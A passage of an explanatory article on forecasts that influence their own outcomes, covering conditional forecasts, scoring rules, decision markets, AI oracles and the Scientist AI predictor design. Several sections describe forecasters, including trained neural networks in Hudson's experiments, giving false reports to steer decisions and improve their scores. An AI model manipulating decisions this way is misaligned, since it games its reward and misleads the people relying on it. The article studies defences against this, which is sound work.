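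If a forecast can move the chance of an event by 30 points in either direction, someone who knew nothing could produce the same record by assigning the two forecasts at random to events that would otherwise have a 50% chance. In general, influence can account for a difference in outcome rates of at most twice the largest change that a single forecast can cause.

A decision-maker can't tell from the record how large that change is, but can often use common sense to put a limit on it. A bot's forecast of Tesla's quarterly deliveries on Metaculus presumably has no effect on how many cars Tesla delivers, so a good score on such questions is good evidence of skill. A bank's risk estimate affects the interest rate, which might change a borrower's chance of default by several percentage points. That is too much to ignore if the bank is comparing borrowers with risks of 5% and 10%. When doctors withdraw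 life support because of a poor prognosis, the chance of death rises to practically 100%, so the deaths that follow can't show that the prognosis was right.

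## How can a decision-maker obtain forecasts that stay informative?

A doctor choosing between treatments needs to know the patient's chance of survival under each one. A forecast of what will happen doesn't provide this, because it includes a guess about what the doctor will do.

Conditional forecasts stay informative because each one gives the chance of an outcome if someone takes a stated action. In the invented hospital, the flagged patients have an 80% chance of dying without treatment, 50% with the usual treatment and 15% with the better one. A doctor can compare these forecasts and pick the better treatment without making the other two forecasts wrong.

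Past records alone may not supply these numbers. Suppose doctors gave a new drug to the 100 sickest patients on a ward, and 40 of them died. Another 100 patients with milder cases did not get the drug, and 20 of them died. The drug seems to double the death rate. But if 70 of the sickest patients would have died without it, the drug saved 30 lives. The correct conditional forecasts for those patients are a 40% death rate with the drug and 70% without it, and the records do not contain the second figure.

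### When naming the action is enough

Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified version, an outbreak always happens without distancing and never with it. As with the nurse who visited only high-risk patients, no single forecast probability can be correct. But a forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are correct whatever the government decides.

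This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it names. If a frightening forecast also leads people to stay at home voluntarily, the chance of an outbreak without official distancing depends on the forecast again. The forecaster would then have to specify people's behavior as well as the government's. Suppose you know which things can influence which, but nothing more about how they do so. Boeken and colleagues prove that you can then be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if the stated conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. They acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming that every route is blocked.

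If the actions are described vaguely, a forecast can still affect its own outcome. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. If the forecaster predicts that she won't enjoy one of them, she may order something cheap there and have a disappointing meal. She could avoid this by asking about each dish, but she would need many more forecasts. Hudson shows that the diner could find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 dishes.

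### How an expert can gain from a false conditional forecast

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by giving a false one, as with the false warning of a jam on Route A. Suppose a company must choose between two actions, and an expert knows that action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 10%. The company will take whichever action the expert says is more likely to succeed. It will then grade the expert by squared error on that action alone, since it never sees how the other would have turned out.

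| Report on A | Report on B | Company's choice | Chance of success | Expert's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The expert gains by claiming that A has only a 5% chance, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The lie won't show in the expert's record, because over many such decisions the expert will have given B a 10% chance, and B will have succeeded 10% of the time.

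In a more serious case described by Hudson, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying in intensive care without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the hospital will provide the extra care, and the forecaster's expected squared error will be 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that more than 90% would die even with the extra care, the hospital won't provide it. The forecaster is then graded only on the correct 90% forecast, with an expected squared error of 0.09, and 70 more patients in every 100 die.

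An expert can also gain by steering the decision toward an option that others have misjudged. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company that uses a market to choose between solar and wind power. The market pays experts for improving on its current forecasts, which give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. But if she also claims that wind has no chance, the company will still choose solar. She will then make money from her solar correction, while the company makes the worse investment.

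Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that every *symmetric* scoring rule shares this flaw with squared error. A symmetric rule treats every outcome alike, so it doesn't favor success over failure. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule can both reward a single expert for accuracy about that action and guarantee that it is the best one.

### Sometimes choosing at random

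An expert can lie safely about action A only if the company will then never try it. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide the expert's penalty by the chance that the chosen action had.

Suppose the company takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the expert is honest, the company has a 90% chance of taking A, and the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.24/0.9 = 0.24 for A and 0.1 × 0.09/0.1 = 0.09 for B. The chances cancel, so the expert can't reduce the total of 0.33 by changing which action the company prefers. Reporting 5% for A adds the square of the 55-point miss, which raises the total to 0.63.

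Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make honesty about every action the expert's uniquely best policy unless every action has some chance of being chosen. If the company will never take A, the expert's report about A can't affect the score, so the expert has no incentive to report truthfully about A.

The company gets this information by sometimes taking the worse action, which lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. It could take the worse action only 1% of the time and succeed 59.5% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the penalty for the forecast about that action by 100. If B succeeded after a 10% forecast, the squared error of 0.81 would become a penalty of 81. When the scores are payments, giving an action a smaller chance raises the largest possible payment. If an unweighted payment could reach $100 and the company had a budget of $2,000, it would have to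 give every action at least a 5% chance. With 20 possible actions, these minimum chances would add up to 100%, and the forecasts could no longer affect the choice.

The company must also keep its promise to choose at random after it has read the forecasts. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who has learned which of two software developers is faster and must still risk hiring the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior". A doctor who randomly gave patients the worse treatment would be even harder to defend.

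A decision-maker who doesn't need the probabilities can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay according to the result. If the company pays $1 for a success and nothing for a failure, the expert expects 60 cents from recommending A and 10 cents from recommending B. The 2014 paper shows that payments of this type work for a broad class of preferences, without requiring the decision-maker to choose at random. But the decision-maker has to put a value on the outcomes, which is easy for a company's profits and much harder for a change in a country's laws. The company also learns only that A is better, not whether its chance of success is 60% or 95%.

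### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by using at least two forecasters. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favorable report and takes the action whose report is highest. Both forecasters are then scored on that action. Each receives the other's error minus its own, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

Here is how the first forecaster would fare in the A and B example if the rival is honest:

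| First forecaster's report on A and B | Choice | First forecaster's expected error | Rival's expected error | First forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 5% and 10% | A | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| 60% and 90% | B | 0.73 | 0.09 | −0.64 |

A forecaster can no longer get B chosen by underrating A, because the rival's report of 60% still counts. Overrating B does get it chosen, but the forecaster then loses heavily on B. Neither forecaster gains from an easier question, because it is just as easy for the other.

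If both forecasters report 5% for A, the company chooses B and both score zero. But either could then switch to reporting 60%, get A chosen and gain 0.30, which the other would lose. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster could do better by changing its reports, the decision-maker takes the best action and learns its true chance. He also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must have the same zero-sum form. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

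The forecasters still have only a weak reason to be honest about actions nobody takes. If the decision-maker is willing to choose at random among several good actions, a version of the scheme rewards honesty about all of them. Unlike the scheme of Chen and colleagues, this version doesn't require the decision-maker to risk taking a terrible action.

Hudson's main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose action A has a 60% chance and B has 55%, but the rival thinks B has only 20%. If the first forecaster is honest, the company takes A and both forecasters score zero. If it reports 61% for B, the company takes B, the slightly worse action, and the forecaster gains about 0.12 because the rival's estimate for B is so far off.

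Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Unlike ordinary training, the training gave each network credit for how its forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions improved early and then fell sharply. They had learned to influence the choice, and the simulated decision-maker's results stopped improving. When each network competed with a copy of itself, its accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

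In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Making two slightly different versions of a network compete reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the credit for influence. These results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and Hudson hasn't shown that the method works on real data.

### Taking away the reward for predictable outcomes

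Boeken and colleagues have an impossibility result that covers ordinary scoring rules when people may react to forecasts in any way, and they propose two ways around it. The first applies when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best given the forecasts. It pays the forecaster for good outcomes and adds a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by recommending a worse action.

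In the A and B example, if a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the actions differ in expected value by 0.5. The bonus must stay below that difference, for example 0.4 times one minus the squared error. An honest forecaster then expects 0.6 from the result and about 0.30 from the bonus, for a total of 0.90. A forecaster who gets B chosen expects 0.1 and 0.36, for a total of 0.46. The bonus also gives the forecaster a reason to report exactly 60% for A, which payment by results alone wouldn't do. But the decision-maker has to know in advance how much each outcome is worth and that the actions differ in expected value by at least some minimum amount.

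The other method grades only the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Boeken and colleagues estimate the event's own uncertainty from repeated cases and remove it from the squared error. If an action succeeds in a share s of n similar cases, and the forecast was p, the penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtraction adjusts for luck, since even a correct forecast will usually differ a little from the observed share. Suppose A succeeds in 60 of 100 cases. A forecast of 60% gets a penalty of about −0.002, and a forecast of 70% gets about 0.008. Over many sets of cases, the penalty for a correct forecast averages zero, whether the action is A or B.

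So the expert no longer gains by steering the company from A to B. But if the company always takes the action that looks better, the expert doesn't lose by it either, because the company doesn't take A and so never tests the false report about it. The expert would lose by a false report only if the company had some chance of taking each action. The method also needs at least two comparable cases for each action taken, so it can't be used to grade advice about a single election or war.

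Conditional forecasts can also help with retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining produces a correct and stable model if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, the model is flexible enough, and every action still has some chance of being chosen. The invented hospital's retrained models alternated between good and bad, but if a model learned a separate death rate for each treatment, its forecasts would not need to change when doctors changed the treatment.

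### Grading only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to grade a forecast only when nobody has read it, so that it can't influence the event. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes this for AI *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. After the oracle answers, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. If the answer is hidden, a program later grades it against what happened. If people read it, the oracle gets the same reward whatever it said.

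The oracle is scored only on hidden answers, which can't influence anyone. The usual theory of proper scoring therefore applies again, and the oracle's best policy is to report the probability that the event would happen if nobody read the answer.

Whether people want that number depends on their question. In the election with complacent supporters, the oracle would answer 60%, but publishing that answer would lower the candidate's chance to 50%. A reader who wanted to know who would win would overestimate the candidate's chance by ten points. The same kind of answer is ideal for the town with the weak levee. If the oracle answers "an 80% chance of failure if nobody reads this," the town learns how dangerous it would be to do nothing, and the answer remains informative after the town has reinforced the levee.

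The method provides little feedback. If the device hides 1% of answers, the oracle has to answer about 100 questions for each one it can learn from. Hiding more answers would speed up learning, but people would get fewer forecasts, and some could die if a flood warning were hidden. The separation can also fail if someone leaks a hidden answer, or if a similar system publishes the same forecast elsewhere. The reward gives the oracle no incentive to manipulate its readers, but training could still produce a system with goals other than the reward.

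### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to prevent a forecaster from acquiring goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes their design, called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of initial assumptions and a fixed collection of data.

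In the data, what someone claimed is kept separate from what is true. If a newspaper article says that a bank is sound, the predictor learns that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date. Whether the bank is sound is a separate statement, whose probability the predictor has to estimate. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from merely imitating what people write, including what they write to further their own goals.

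Bengio and colleagues also require *consequence-invariant* training, meaning that no version of the predictor gains an advantage from the effects of its published forecasts. Developers therefore cannot use reinforcement learning on those effects or select the version that proved most accurate after release. They may add later events to a future predictor's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

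The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. In the bank-run example, it could estimate the chance of a run after each possible announcement, and separate software would find that 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The software would then choose among them by rules that people have written and can inspect. If no announcement were self-consistent, the software would pick one that comes close. Someone still has to decide that calm is better than panic, but that decision is now visible in the rules instead of hidden inside the forecaster.

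Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even though nothing rewards it. For harms that would require many coordinated false forecasts, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this happening. They group predictors by how well they do on the training objective and take the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group before training. The limit is that fraction multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase the fraction within a group. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous and training could increase that fraction at most a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million.

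Those two numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because causing such harm takes a very specific pattern of errors, and that training does not directly favor such predictors. These arguments are plausible, but the guarantee depends on them.

A second objection is that a system's answers might leave out relevant information it has learned. The design requires the predictor's reasoning to pass through explicit statements that people can check, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem. They also haven't supplied a finished algorithm for separating claims from facts. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that influence each other. Removing rewards for influence also might not prevent the kind of feedback through data seen in the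 policing models.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes one use of the predictor. When an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate code allows the installation only if the risks are below preset limits. The paper presents this as a complement to safety checks on the whole system.

### Withholding some forecasts

An organization that already uses a forecasting model can find out how much the forecasts influence outcomes by withholding some of them at random. Suppose a hospital hides its model's warnings from doctors for a random half of 200 high-risk patients, and 50 of those 100 patients die. If only 15 of the 100 patients whose doctors see the warnings die, the warnings are probably saving lives. If 80 of them die, doctors are responding to the warnings in a harmful way.

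The hidden forecasts also provide a fairer test of the model. If it gave those patients a 50% risk of death and half of them died, its forecasts were accurate for the usual treatment. The hospital can retrain the model on these patients alone, so that it doesn't learn to predict low risk from cases where the forecast was shown and treatment then succeeded.

The hospital needs far fewer patients to detect a large effect than a small one. With about 30 patients in each group, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 50% to 15%. It would need about 6,000 in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 18% as reliably. The comparison can also mislead if doctors learn from the visible warnings and start treating similar patients in the hidden group differently, because that group would then no longer show what happens without the model.

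Withholding a warning is hard to justify once there is good evidence that warnings save lives. The best time to run the experiment is when the model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. A hospital that can't install the software everywhere at once could choose the order of the wards at random and compare wards that have it with wards that don't have it yet. A national election forecast is harder to test, because a newspaper can't publish it while keeping it from a random half of the voters.

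Banks have a related problem because, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, lending data may include only the loans a bank approved, so the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them. This is a mild version of the random choice that Chen and colleagues require, and for small loans the cost might be only a few extra defaults.

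### Recording what people did

Experiments are easier to interpret when the organization keeps a log of its actions. For each case, a useful log includes the forecast, whether anyone saw it, what they did next, and what else they knew at the time. With such a log, Captain Deployment could have seen that recorded crime was high only where she had sent extra officers. If some choices were random, the log should also include the probability of each, because the weighted scores depend on it.

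A log can't replace the experiment. In the example of the new drug, a complete list of who received it would still make it look deadly, because doctors gave it to the sickest patients. Recording how ill each patient was would help, but doctors may notice things they don't write down.

Fybish and Susnjak propose that developers assess how strongly a model's forecasts influence outcomes and how serious the effects could be, then choose safeguards to match. A shop that forecasts umbrella sales needs less protection than a hospital that forecasts deaths.

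### Did the decision need a forecast?

Sometimes a decision-maker can do just as well without individual forecasts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined this possibility in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). Wisconsin uses an early-warning system that estimates each student's risk of dropping out, so that schools can help those who need it most.

Nearly ten years of data showed that the system ranked students accurately by risk. The evidence that it helped those students was much weaker. The estimates suggested that it might have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they couldn't reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

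They also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without a separate risk estimate for each student, using only information about students' surroundings, such as their schools and districts. For example, if 40% of students at one school dropped out and 5% at another, and risks varied little within each school, sending tutors to the first school would reach nearly the same students as individual forecasts would, without labeling any of them as likely to fail.

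Even if a model is very accurate and the help works, the model adds little when a simpler rule would direct the same help to the same people. Before paying for better forecasts, a state could compare the students each method would select and ask whether the difference is worth more than the extra tutors it could hire with the money.
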